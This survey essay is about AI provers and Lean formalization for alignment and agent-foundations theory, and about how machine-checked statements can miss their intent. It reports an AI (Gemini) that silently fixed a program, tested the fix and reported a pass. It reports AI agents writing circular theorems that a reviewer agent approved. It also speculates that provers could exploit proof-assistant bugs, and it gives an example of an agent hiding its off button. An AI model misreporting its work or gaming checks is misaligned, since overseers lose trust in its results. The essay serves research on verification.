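The conjecture was sixteen months old when this proof appeared, and the proof hasn't yet helped anyone understand why the conjecture is true. Lorell published it only in Lean, because he considered the argument unfit for "even impolite human company". He thinks a proof with a nearly optimal constant would be much more informative. If the true constant is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably doesn't depend on whatever makes the theorem true. One participant who had used a lot of computing power on the problem didn't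 think it especially important to the wider research programme.

### A counterexample in the comments

AI also helped to reject a stronger version of the theorem. Lorell's inequality adds the errors together, so the deterministic latent can be worse at mediation if it makes up for this elsewhere. One participant wanted a deterministic latent that is at least as good at mediation as the stochastic one, with redundancy errors larger by at most a constant factor.

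Someone who described the discussion as above their head posted a reply from Claude Opus 5 that contained a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. X and Y share 0.531 bits of information, and knowing Y leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X. A stochastic latent that reveals X 1% of the time and is otherwise blank lowers the mediation error by 1%, from 0.531 to 0.526 bits, and its redundancy error is only 1% of 0.469, or 0.0047 bits.

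A constant function has no redundancy error, but its mediation error is 0.531 bits, which is slightly too high. Every other function of X and Y has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times that of the stochastic latent. If the stochastic latent reveals X only 0.1% of the time, the ratio becomes 1,000, so no fixed constant factor works.

Opus 5 also noted that the failure is narrow, because if slightly more mediation error were allowed, the constant function would be acceptable when the latent reveals X rarely enough. It suggested strengthening Lorell's theorem instead by weighting the mediation error differently from the other errors. The participant agreed that the proposed version was false, but preferred to pursue a weaker version that they found neater than the sum.

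This is close to what Kosoy hoped for. An attractive statement failed in a very simple case, and the person who proposed it learned this from a comment on a blog post instead of from months of failed attempts to prove it. AI can also find simple cases where a proposed definition fails, once researchers have said what the definition should achieve.

Decision theorists could also use this kind of help. Someone could propose a definition of "would" and ask an AI to prove what an agent that uses it does in Newcomb's problem, in the choice between $5 and $10, and in hundreds of other cases. If the agent takes the $5, the definition is bad. But if it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, some people will reject the definition and others will consider it confirmed. More examples might change their minds, but a proof of what the agent does would not settle who is right.

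### Reports from other theorists

Researchers in fields with settled definitions are more enthusiastic about AI. Kearns and Roth reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (May 2026) that AI could write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. They study machine learning theory, where a researcher can often write such a sketch in terms everyone already understands.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) is more pessimistic. Einstein described discovery as an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by logical deduction. Using general relativity as a case study, Zahavy argues that AI is quickly mastering deduction but has no mechanism for the jump. The paper dates from January, before most of the year's major results. Even if Zahavy is right, Kosoy's loop only needs a person to make the jump and an AI to quickly deduce the consequences.

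While Levine was writing the survey, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, which Levine released for mathematicians to work on. Deciding which of these problems are worth the effort is harder than generating them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, wants to explain how neural networks work so that it can predict how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. A good explanation is hard to define, but ARC has found a way to make the idea more exact. According to *Returning to ARC*, which ARC's executive director wrote in mid-2026, an explanation should make it possible to estimate a network's behaviour by analysing its workings instead of just running it many times. ARC conjectures that such estimates always improve faster with added computing power than the best estimates from experiments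 do. The conjecture is still bold, but researchers can test it on particular networks, and it gives a prover a much more definite problem than "explain this network".

When GPT-5.6 was current, ARC's researchers were already using "extensive AI assistance", and ARC was hiring someone to automate its technical work as quickly as possible. The director gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The director favors doing the work now partly because AI's conceptual research may still be "slop" when little time is left.

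## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

Suppose a researcher wants AI systems that people can always switch off. To prove anything about such systems, the researcher first has to define the property, for example as "an agent accepts shutdown if it stops whenever someone presses its off button". The researcher then writes the definition in Lean, along with a theorem about the agents that meet it, and someone has to prove the theorem. Each step can go wrong, but Lean's kernel checks only the proof, so people have to check that the definition captures the intuition and that the Lean code states the definition and theorem correctly.

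In February 2026 Tao warned that a Lean proof can be worthless if it relies on extra axioms, or if a subtle error in the statement allows a proof on a technicality. He thought such errors were a particular risk when AI had also written the statement.

### A definition that misses the concept

An agent that hides its off button meets the definition of accepting shutdown, because nobody ever presses the button. Any theorem about all agents that meet this definition therefore covers that agent too. Even if the Lean code matches the definition perfectly and the proof is valid, the theorem doesn't show that people can switch the system off.

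Translation into Lean can introduce further errors. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib picks a value where mathematicians would say none exists. For example, 1/0 is 0, and the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse is the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI translation that went wrong because of this convention. The textbook states that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. It assumes that the matrices have inverses, but the Lean version didn't require this. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions in Lean, but it doesn't contain the identity.

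This statement was false, so anyone trying to prove it would eventually have noticed. An error that leaves the statement provable is harder to notice. *h1* (2026), a paper on an AI prover, reports that a formal version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which is about four-dimensional spaces, omitted the standard condition that any two points can be separated. A proof of that version would not have established the result geometers wanted.

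### An extra assumption that carries the result

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an error by its own AI agents, which translate whole research papers into Lean. A remark in one paper stated that if a function has a certain property, the solution of the paper's equation converges. The agents wrote a theorem that assumed the property and concluded the same property, omitting the equation and its solution. A theorem of this form, "if P, then P", can be proved in Lean with one word, `id`, the function that returns its input. Another agent, whose job was to compare the formal statement with the paper, approved the theorem.

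More often, the extra assumption replaces only part of the proof. Another of the papers proves that a moving system never speeds up and that its speed falls faster than 1/t, where t is time. The agents' version assumes that the velocity tends to zero, along with several other facts that the paper derives. The resulting theorem is true but may cover fewer systems than the original.

The agents may add an assumption when repeated attempts at a proof have failed, and sometimes they are right to. In one case, a published proof used a condition "by hypothesis" that was missing from the theorem's statement. The agents added the condition to the theorem, and the human reviewers counted the result as faithful.

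Some projects label such shortcuts. The Reservoir page for *formal-mathfin*, a Lean library of mathematical finance, classifies 804 results. It lists 766 as proved in full, 18 as restatements of existing lemmas, and 20 as proving less than the result they are named after. (The page's summary gives 19 for the last group, but its list of limitations gives 20, which matches the total.) All 20 have complete proofs without `sorry`, but eleven assume a structure that already contains the textbook conclusion, three rely on some other unproved result, and six cover only special cases. For example, the library checks a formula for the price of an option on the more valuable of two assets only in the limit where the option costs nothing to exercise.

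### Assumptions that contradict each other

Here is an invented theorem about shutdown. A researcher wants an agent that obeys its off button and is otherwise hard-working, and writes two conditions. If someone has pressed the button, the agent shuts down. If its task is unfinished, the agent works. In Lean, an agent can be a function `act` that chooses an action in each situation:

```
inductive Action | work | shutDown

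structure Situation where
  pressed : Bool
  unfinished : Bool

structure AcceptsShutdown (act : Situation → Action) : Prop where
  obeys : ∀ s, s.pressed = true → act s = .shutDown
  works : ∀ s, s.unfinished = true → act s = .work

theorem never_harms (causesHarm : (Situation → Action) → Prop)
    (act : Situation → Action) (h : AcceptsShutdown act) :
    ¬ causesHarm act := by
  have h1 := h.obeys ⟨true, true⟩ rfl
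  have h2 := h.works ⟨true, true⟩ rfl
  rw [h1] at h2
  cases h2
```

The theorem states that no agent that accepts shutdown causes harm. Its proof uses the situation `⟨true, true⟩`, in which someone presses the button during an unfinished task. The first condition requires the agent to shut down, and the second requires it to work. It can't do both, so no agent meets the definition. The same four lines also prove the opposite conclusion, that every agent that accepts shutdown causes harm, as was the case with the contradictory definition of a trustworthy agent.

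One warning sign is that the proof works for any meaning of "causes harm". The contradiction is easy to spot here, but a serious definition might have 30 conditions spread across several files, and an AI prover might use a contradiction between two of them without anyone noticing. No program can decide for every set of assumptions whether it is consistent.

To fix the definition, the researcher could require the agent to work only if its task is unfinished and nobody has pressed the button. Some agents meet the new definition, and Lean rejects the old proof. The researcher then has to define harm and find a real argument.

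*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 lecture, gives an even shorter example, a valid theorem that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. It also describes a less clear-cut case, a project that builds the functions on a scientific calculator from a single operation. Some of the project's corollaries depend on a condition, and nobody has supplied an example that satisfies it. These corollaries may therefore apply to nothing, and the project labels them as conditional.

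### A weaker theorem under a famous name

In November 2025 Aristotle proved the Lean version of Erdős problem 124. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, explained in a discussion among Lean users that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn, 2025).

The problem is about adding up powers of certain numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, using each power at most once. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of this kind. In the easier version, 1 counts as a power of each number. The powers in order are then

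1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, …

Each power is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones, so every whole number is a sum of some of them. In the harder version the list starts with 3, so this argument fails at the first step.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) treats this as an error in the formal statement, which was weaker than Erdős intended. But Bloom pointed out that Erdős asked the easier version in two collections from 1997, though Erdős may have written it down wrongly. If so, the formal statement that Aristotle proved matches what Erdős wrote but not what he meant to ask.

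Counting resolved formal statements can also overstate the number of problems solved. An AI system from Google DeepMind resolved nine formal statements of Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, these belong to seven problems, of which only four were clearly resolved. Two of the seven are still open, because the system settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

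A Lean package on Reservoir has a more precise title. The package disproves Erdős's original form of the unit distance conjecture by showing that for every constant C, some large sets of n points have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance one. According to its page, a well-known benchmark requires a stronger theorem, with a fixed number in place of C/log log n. Because C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, the package's theorem doesn't refute the n^(1+ε) version of the conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May.

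Questions that ask for a number can also be answered without being solved. *h1* gives the example of an open problem about the largest possible number of a certain kind of quantum measurement. A person or AI free to fill in the answer could write "the largest possible number", which is correct by definition. The benchmark therefore omits such questions or includes rewritten versions.

### Are formal methods "slopless"?

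*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (Quinn and von Hippel, 2026) argues that, contrary to a popular idea, AI output can be sloppy even if it comes with a machine-checked proof. Most of its examples are about programs because Quinn and von Hippel work on AI systems that write software and prove it secure.

The program in the proof may not be the program that people run. Quinn and von Hippel gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked for a test. Gemini corrected the program while copying it, tested the corrected copy, and reported that it had passed. Similarly, an AI might simplify a program that is too complex for it to verify, and so remove the bugs the user wanted to find.

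Deciding how much of the world to describe is also hard. A program runs on a chip, and a program that controls a nuclear reactor also depends on the reactor's physics. Some attacks exploit differences between a real chip and the engineers' model of it. Researchers can add more of these details to the theorem, but then its statement becomes so long that checking it is as hard as checking the program.

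Quinn and von Hippel's last group of worries, headed "Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust", is about the proof assistants themselves. One proof assistant, ACL2, has a command that lets users bypass its safeguards, and they use it to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. The developers of another, Agda, had recorded 83 bugs that allowed a proof of a false statement, nine of them still open. An honest mathematician is unlikely to run into such a bug, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit one. Quinn and von Hippel couldn't yet name a case where this had happened.

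One reader replied that these weaknesses come from the priorities of Lean's developers rather than anything fundamental, and that the kernel had no holes as far as they knew. They thought a more serious problem was that Lean can run arbitrary code while processing a file, and later noted that Lean now has a checker designed to withstand cheating. Another reader suggested writing programs directly in Lean to avoid translation. Quinn and von Hippel agreed that this would help, but expected most people to keep using Python and TypeScript.

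A third reader had thought the post's message was "obvious and well-known" and was sad that the post was needed. Another reply to Quinn and von Hippel listed the gaps between what people want, what they say they want, and what someone else writes in Lean.

The replies are convincing about cheating, which better software can largely prevent. They don't offer a comparable fix for bad definitions. Quinn and von Hippel themselves now think a main way to make progress is to help people work out and check specifications.

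### How often are formal statements wrong?

Measured error rates vary widely with the model and the material. *Beyond Compilation* tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent running on GPT-5.2, with access to Lean and a search tool, produced 198 translations that Lean accepted as well formed. Two AI judges rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong. So at least 27% of the translations Lean accepted didn't mean the same thing as the textbook statement.

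Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 translate many more statements correctly, but they also helped it make wrong translations compile. Without any tools, it produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges rejected nine of them. With error messages alone, it produced 203 that compiled, and the judges rejected 76.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements without tools, and Lean accepted about 95% of the results. Among the accepted translations, a review by two AI models found four wrong statements, about 1%. The true rate may be higher, because the two reviewers checked only translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and in earlier tests their review missed about one error in six. The textbooks are also freely available online, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

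Research papers are harder to formalize faithfully. Bai and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra formalize 20 papers on optimization, and all the Lean code compiled without `sorry`. Four experts then compared 494 definitions and theorems with the papers and judged 21 (4.3%) unfaithful. The errors were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst one a quarter of the items were unfaithful.

People make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the statements of 50 recent theorems in Lean by hand and reviewed each one thoroughly. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the Lean statements. They also found that another seven of the published theorems were false as written because each lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems gives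 an upper bound with a factor of log ℓ, so the bound is zero when ℓ is 1, but the quantity it bounds is positive.

Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a collection run by Google DeepMind, had merged 511 corrections by October 2026 and contained 3,604 formalized statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the collection, sorts 291 corrected errors by cause. In at least 83% of them, the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the mistake was made in formalizing it.

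All these figures come from established mathematics, where a translator can usually look up what a term means. Nobody seems to have measured the error rate in agent foundations. It is probably higher, because researchers there often introduce new concepts that no library contains and few people know well enough to check.

### What can an audit catch?

The quickest check is to list the axioms a theorem depends on, but the list doesn't include assumptions in the theorem's own statement. If a theorem assumes that 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4, Lean reports no suspicious axioms. The invented theorem about shutdown passes this check too.

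For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's manual recommends a tool, Comparator. A person first writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then compiles the submitted proof in isolation and rechecks it with the kernel. It accepts the proof only if the statement is identical to the trusted one and the proof uses only permitted axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator to test AI models on open Erdős problems. Comparator stops a model from changing a definition to make the problem trivial, or from switching off the kernel's check. But if the trusted statement is wrong, Comparator will still accept a proof of it.

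Someone therefore has to read the statement, and good organization can make this a small job. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of AI-written formalizations of economics and computer science papers. A single proof can take more than 100,000 lines, but each paper has a short separate file with only its definitions and theorems. Duclaux and colleagues, who study programs that read each other's code, similarly list ten definitions for readers to check. A careful reader of such a file can spot a weakened theorem or an assumption that repeats the conclusion, but has to know Lean well, including conventions such as the one about matrix inverses.

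Test lemmas, small theorems that should hold if a definition is right, can catch errors that a reader misses. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 of them. For the invented definition of accepting shutdown, an obvious test is to prove that at least one agent meets it. The attempt would fail and reveal the contradiction. Testing for the agent that hides its button would be harder, because a situation in the Lean code records only whether someone has pressed the button and whether the task is unfinished, which leaves no way to describe hiding the button.

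AI provers can also test statements. Google DeepMind regularly runs AlphaProof on Formal Conjectures to look for proofs and disproofs, and the results mostly reveal errors in the statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* mentions an Erdős problem whose Lean version mistakenly required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Repeated failure to find a proof can also suggest that a statement is false. In the learning theory library *AI4SLT*, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review while the agent kept restructuring its proofs, until a person found counterexamples.

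Another method is to have someone restate the theorem independently. In Garg's workflow, one AI model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. This is more systematic than Demski's approach, which found gaps in his project by asking a model what its own code proved. But Garg warns that the models may miss the same errors. A stronger version is to write two formal statements separately and prove in Lean that they are equivalent, which catches any mistake that only one of the translators made.

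It also helps if someone writes the formal statement before anyone has a proof. OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem used the statement already in Formal Conjectures, with only technical changes. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the proof. Agent foundations has few statements like this, since researchers often revise a definition while trying to prove something about it.

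Garg's library also has a dashboard that shows each statement from a paper next to its Lean version and the AI's translation back into ordinary mathematics. A reviewer records whether they match. A separate report lists any assumptions added along the way. For one of Garg's papers, it listed the assumption that certain probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, which a strict inequality requires and the paper had left implicit. Garg considers having people compare the statements the main bottleneck in formalizing papers with AI. The reviewer checks the Lean version only against the paper, so if the paper's definition of accepting shutdown ignores hidden buttons, a matching Lean version will repeat the mistake.

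## How much of the needed theory is already in proof-assistant libraries?

Lean libraries now cover much of the logic and computability theory that agent foundations relies on. Coverage of theories about agents themselves is much patchier, and libraries often define the same concept differently.

### Why a missing definition matters

An AI prover can only prove theorems about concepts that somebody has defined in Lean. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on a new library for computer science, describes AI provers as "bottlenecked by the abstractions available in the underlying proof assistant". An AI agent can write missing definitions, as Claude did for the plasma theorem, but then someone has to judge whether the definitions are right.

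A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, and its definition is easy to formalize incorrectly. Defining a trader in Lean as any function that takes the day and the price history and returns a list of orders would be too broad, because Lean's functions include ones that no computer can calculate.

With such a function, a trader could exploit any market whose prices a computer can calculate. No such market can price every provable statement above 50 cents and every disprovable one below, because a program could then use the prices to separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which is impossible. The trader could therefore always find a provable statement that costs at most 50 cents or a disprovable one that costs at least 50 cents. It could buy a share of the former or sell a share of the latter, wait for the proof or disproof to appear, make a profit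 of at least 50 cents, and repeat forever. With this definition of a trader, the theorem that computable logical inductors exist would be false.

The correct definition limits a trader's running time, so to write it in Lean, one needs a model of computation that counts steps.

### Computability and running time

Mathlib covers the basic theory of what programs can compute with unlimited time. It defines the partial recursive functions, a standard mathematical description of everything a program can compute, and contains a proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. It also defines several kinds of Turing machine, an idealized computer with finitely many instructions and unlimited memory.

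Running time is harder to formalize, because a function in Lean doesn't record how many steps it takes. As of April 2026, Mathlib defined polynomial time using a machine that stores data in stacks. The definition counts how often the machine applies its step function, but one such step can add and remove several items. Each machine has finitely many instructions, so this can change the running time by at most a constant factor, which doesn't affect whether it is polynomial.

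CSLib, which launched in February 2026, is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Barrett and colleagues found that many standard models of computation had never been formalized, and that existing formalizations tended to be in isolated repositories. They knew of only one systematic attempt to formalize running times in Lean, which was Geoffrey Irving's formalization of debate protocols from AI safety. In these protocols, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge with much less computing power.

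In the white paper's simplest method for measuring running time, the programmer marks each operation that counts. For example, one can mark every comparison in merge sort, then prove that sorting n items takes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons, or 10,000 for 1,000 items. However, if the programmer forgets a mark, Lean will accept a bound that is too low. The method also can't prove that no algorithm is faster than some limit, because that is a claim about all possible programs. The definition of a logical inductor also refers to all efficient traders, so it needs a precise definition of the machines they run on.

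By May 2026, CSLib had a single-tape machine of this kind, a definition of polynomial time, and a proof that running one polynomial-time machine after another takes polynomial time. The second machine's running time depends on the length of the first machine's output, so the proof bounds that length, using the fact that a machine can lengthen its output by at most one symbol per step.

Barrett and colleagues scheduled complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, for 2027. Another project got there first. By October 2026, *Complexitylib*, a Lean library developed with AI coding assistants, contained many of the subject's central theorems:

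- **The Cook–Levin theorem.** One can turn any problem whose solutions are quick to check into the question of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.
- **The time hierarchy theorem.** With enough extra time, machines can solve problems that they couldn't solve before.
- **The PCP theorem.** One can write the solution to any such problem in a form that a checker can test, with a small chance of error, by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits.

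The library also contains a universal machine that simulates any other machine with only a polynomial slowdown. The existence proof for logical inductors simulates traders this way, so a Lean version of the proof could probably use this machine.

### Logic

Formalization of Gödel's incompleteness theorems started in 1986, when Natarajan Shankar worked on the first theorem, which states that any reasonable system of arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. Lawrence Paulson later proved both theorems in Isabelle, but his version of the second uses finite sets instead of whole numbers. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes the proofs in *Foundation*, the library that Duclaux and colleagues used to study programs that read each other's code. As far as Saitou and Noguchi know, these are the first complete formal proofs of both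 theorems entirely within arithmetic. They finished the proofs in September 2024 without any AI-generated code.

In April 2025 they added Solovay's theorem, which shows that the rules of provability logic, known as GL, yield exactly the formulas that Peano arithmetic can prove whichever arithmetical statements replace their letters. The same rules are used in the finite calculation that predicts the outcomes of games between programs with unlimited time to search for proofs.

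*Foundation* also contains Löb's theorem in a form that is easy to reuse. It applies to any system that can construct self-referential sentences and to any notion of provability □ that meets three conditions:

1. If the system proves P, it also proves □P.
2. The system proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
3. The system proves that if □P, then □□P.

If a researcher writes "the agent is certain that P" as a formula of arithmetic, and that formula meets the three derivability conditions, the researcher can apply Löb's theorem to the agent's certainty without proving the theorem again.

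Saitou and Noguchi also proved in Lean that Peano arithmetic satisfies the assumptions of their main theorems, so those theorems don't have the flaw of the invented shutdown theorem, whose conditions no agent could meet.

The library contains much less about short proofs. To show that arithmetic proves a statement, Saitou and Noguchi usually show that the statement is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A theorem in the library then guarantees that a proof exists. This avoids a lot of tedious work, but it doesn't show how long the proof is. Programs such as DupocBot search only for proofs up to a fixed length, so Duclaux and colleagues had to bound proof lengths themselves.

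*Foundation* contains some theorems about proof length. One gives examples of statements that are provable in arithmetic, but only with proofs far too long to write down. Another shows that adding an unprovable statement as an axiom can make some proofs enormously shorter. Saitou and Noguchi call these a first step. Theorems about cooperation usually need the opposite kind of result, a guarantee that a short proof exists.

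### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

Solomonoff induction uses the same idea to make predictions. It gives every computable hypothesis about the source of the data an initial weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's complexity. If the data are an infinite sequence of bits and the true source has complexity K, the expected squared errors of the predicted probabilities add up to at most about (K ln 2)/2. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most about 35, so the predictions must eventually become very accurate. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal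 reasoning.

In 2021 researchers formalized the basic theorems about Kolmogorov complexity in two older proof assistants, HOL4 and Rocq. The HOL4 team cited the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which builds on Solomonoff's work, as one reason.

In *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity* (February 2026), Milovanov announced a Lean formalization of the subject. It includes proofs that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string and that incompressible strings exist. The second result holds because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter programs, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself.

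*Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, which describes the current library, lists essentially all fourteen chapters of a standard textbook by Shen, Uspensky and Vereshchagin. The library also defines the kind of weighted mixture of hypotheses that Solomonoff induction needs.

### Learning, decisions and games

The two learning theory projects described earlier, by Sonoda and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, are both separate from Mathlib.

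The most important result in decision theory is probably the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Suppose an agent chooses between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one outcome and a 70% chance of another. If the agent's preferences meet four conditions, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of that number. One condition is that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Economists' models of agents that maximize expected utility rest on this theorem. Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk proved it in Isabelle in 2018.

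*TCSlib*, a Lean library for theoretical computer science, includes Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a few fairness conditions. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* introduced a Lean library for open-source game theory, and Duclaux and colleagues have since built a much larger one.

Logical induction is less well covered. The Lean code from Demski and Berns's project has known gaps, and a search found no reusable library.

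In the table, "not checked" means only that nobody looked for a formalization while compiling it. One may well exist.

| Topic | Library and date | Proved | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Mathlib, April 2026 | Basic theory of recursive functions; the halting problem | A step count that treats every basic operation separately |
| Running time and complexity | CSLib, May 2026; *Complexitylib*, October 2026 | Polynomial time; Cook–Levin, time hierarchy and PCP theorems | One model that all libraries share |
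| Gödel's theorems and provability logic | *Foundation*, November 2026; Isabelle | Both incompleteness theorems; in *Foundation*, also Löb's and Solovay's | General tools for showing that short proofs exist |
| Kolmogorov complexity | *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, November 2026; HOL4 and Rocq, 2021 | Most of a textbook in Lean; basic theorems in the others | Nothing basic |
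| Solomonoff induction | The same Lean library | Theory of weighted mixtures | Bound on prediction errors not checked |
| Learning theory | Libraries by Sonoda and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Generalization bounds; regression | Useful bounds for neural networks; Mathlib's own coverage not checked |
| Open-source game theory | Library by Duclaux and colleagues, November 2026 | Outcomes of 69 of 78 pairings | Nine pairings that depend on an open question in logic |
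| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Isabelle, 2018 | The theorem | Lean not checked |
| General game theory | *TCSlib*, 2026 | Arrow's theorem, from the related theory of voting | Equilibria not checked |
| Logical induction | None found | | Definition and existence theorem |
| Causal models | Not checked | | |
| Infra-Bayesian theory | Not checked | | |

### One concept, several definitions

A researcher who wants to define logical inductors in Lean could take arithmetic from *Foundation* and efficient computation from CSLib or *Complexitylib*. But someone may first have to make the libraries compatible.

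Mathlib, CSLib, *Complexitylib* and *TCSlib* each define their own Turing machines, and CSLib defines more than one kind. In Lean, a theorem about one kind of machine doesn't apply to another until someone proves that each can simulate the other, a step that a mathematician would skip on paper. *Complexitylib* contains this proof for its own machines and CSLib's multi-tape machines. Each simulation increases the running time by at most a constant factor, so the same problems are solvable in polynomial time under both libraries' definitions. Results about memory use transfer only from *Complexitylib* to CSLib so far.

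Kolmogorov complexity (K) depends on the choice of universal machine, and *IcTheory*, a formalization of a theory of data compression, defines its own. Suppose that a 500-bit program translates programs for one library's machine into programs for another's, and that another 500-bit program translates them back. The two values of K then differ by at most 500, so a string with complexity at least 1,000,000 in one library has complexity at least 999,500 in the other. This difference rarely matters to a theorist, but transferring the bound in Lean still requires proofs that the translations work.

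Libraries that start from the same definitions avoid much of this effort. *Foundation* and Milovanov's project both use Mathlib's definition of computability. This should help anyone who wants to combine them, for example to prove Chaitin's theorem for Peano arithmetic. The theorem states that, for some number c, Peano arithmetic can't prove that any particular string has complexity above c, although almost all strings do.

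Shared definitions also get more testing. If four libraries each have their own definition, a new theorem tests only one of them. In *Complexity Theory in CSLib* (November 2025), Bailey asked other Lean users where the standard complexity classes should go. Bailey had defined some of them to add the P versus NP problem to Formal Conjectures, but wanted a library where people would also prove known relationships between the classes, partly to check that the definitions were right.

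Even compatible definitions don't help if the libraries won't compile together. Lean and Mathlib change often, and each project chooses which versions it uses. In October, *Complexitylib* used Lean 4.35. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) lists a 29 November release of the Kolmogorov complexity library that builds on Lean 4.36, and CSLib's release two days later used a preview of 4.37. Anyone who wants to use all three has to find a version that works for all of them or update the libraries that use older versions.

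AI agents can do this kind of maintenance. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive that collects independent projects by people and AI. When Mathlib changes, an agent updates the whole archive and fixes whatever no longer compiles. This keeps old projects compiling but doesn't merge their definitions, so the archive could still contain several versions of the same concept.

### Tau Ceti

*Tau Ceti* is an attempt to have AI build a single coherent Lean library. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, is setting it up with the Mathlib Initiative. People write roadmaps listing the definitions and theorems an area needs, and in what order. AI agents write all the Lean code, and other AI agents review it.

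The reviewers follow instructions written by people. They look for incorrect formal statements, theorems that apply to nothing, and proofs that only move the difficulty elsewhere. They also check whether a definition duplicates something already in the library and whether it is general enough for others to use. Contributors follow Mathlib's design decisions, and when Mathlib adds a concept that overlaps with one in Tau Ceti, they can switch to Mathlib's version.

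The project's organizers acknowledge that definitions written by AI are "a priori, untrustworthy". They expect trust to come mainly from later work, as people and AI agents prove more theorems with each definition and connect it to other areas. This is reasonable for established mathematics, where a wrong definition will soon conflict with a known theorem. The check would be weaker in agent foundations, which has fewer known theorems.

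In early December 2026, the project's page listed roadmaps for several areas of geometry, algebra and differential equations, but none for logic, computability or learning theory. The organizers want to cover material that graduate students at a specialist conference would know, and to leave recent research to separate projects. Much of agent foundations would count as recent research, but its researchers could write a roadmap for the groundwork they need, such as causal models or expected utility theory, and have AI agents build it. For now, contributors usually have to pay for the AI that writes their code.

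*Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026) introduces a library for inverse problems, which involve working out causes from measurements, such as reconstructing an image of the body from X-rays. The paper suggests that researchers in the field manage the library themselves. Mathlib's reviewers check the statements and also judge the quality of every proof, which is slow, while Tau Ceti leaves both jobs to AI. In the proposed library, people would confirm that each formal statement matches the intended one, but nobody would have to read the proofs. A similar library for agent foundations would let the field's few specialists spend their time on the definitions.

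## Is it worth making formal alignment theory machine-checkable?

A shared Lean library for alignment theory would contain the field's main definitions and theorems, along with its open problems, stated formally but without proofs. Whenever a stronger AI prover came out, someone could run it on all the open problems at once, and Lean would check its proofs. At $50 a problem, about what it cost to run Liu and colleagues' agent on most Putnam problems, trying 200 problems would cost $10,000, though research problems will usually need more computing.

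Felix Harder, a mathematician by training, proposes a small version of such a library in *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding request on Manifund. It could cover work by Wentworth and Kosoy as well as older ideas such as logical induction. Harder would write the definitions and statements by hand and leave most of the proofs to AI. Each result would have a short article in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean file with test lemmas and `sorry` in place of the proofs. Anyone could submit a proof, and Comparator would check that it proves exactly the statement in the file. Harder asked for $7,000 for two months of work, or up to $30,000 for six.

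According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), this plan leaves people in charge of the statements, definitions and assumptions, which are the parts of a checked result they need to understand.

### Existing projects

Anson Berns's library, *Formalized Agent Foundations*, includes ModalAgents, which formalizes programs like FairBot. Berns released the library under a licence that lets anyone reuse and change the code.

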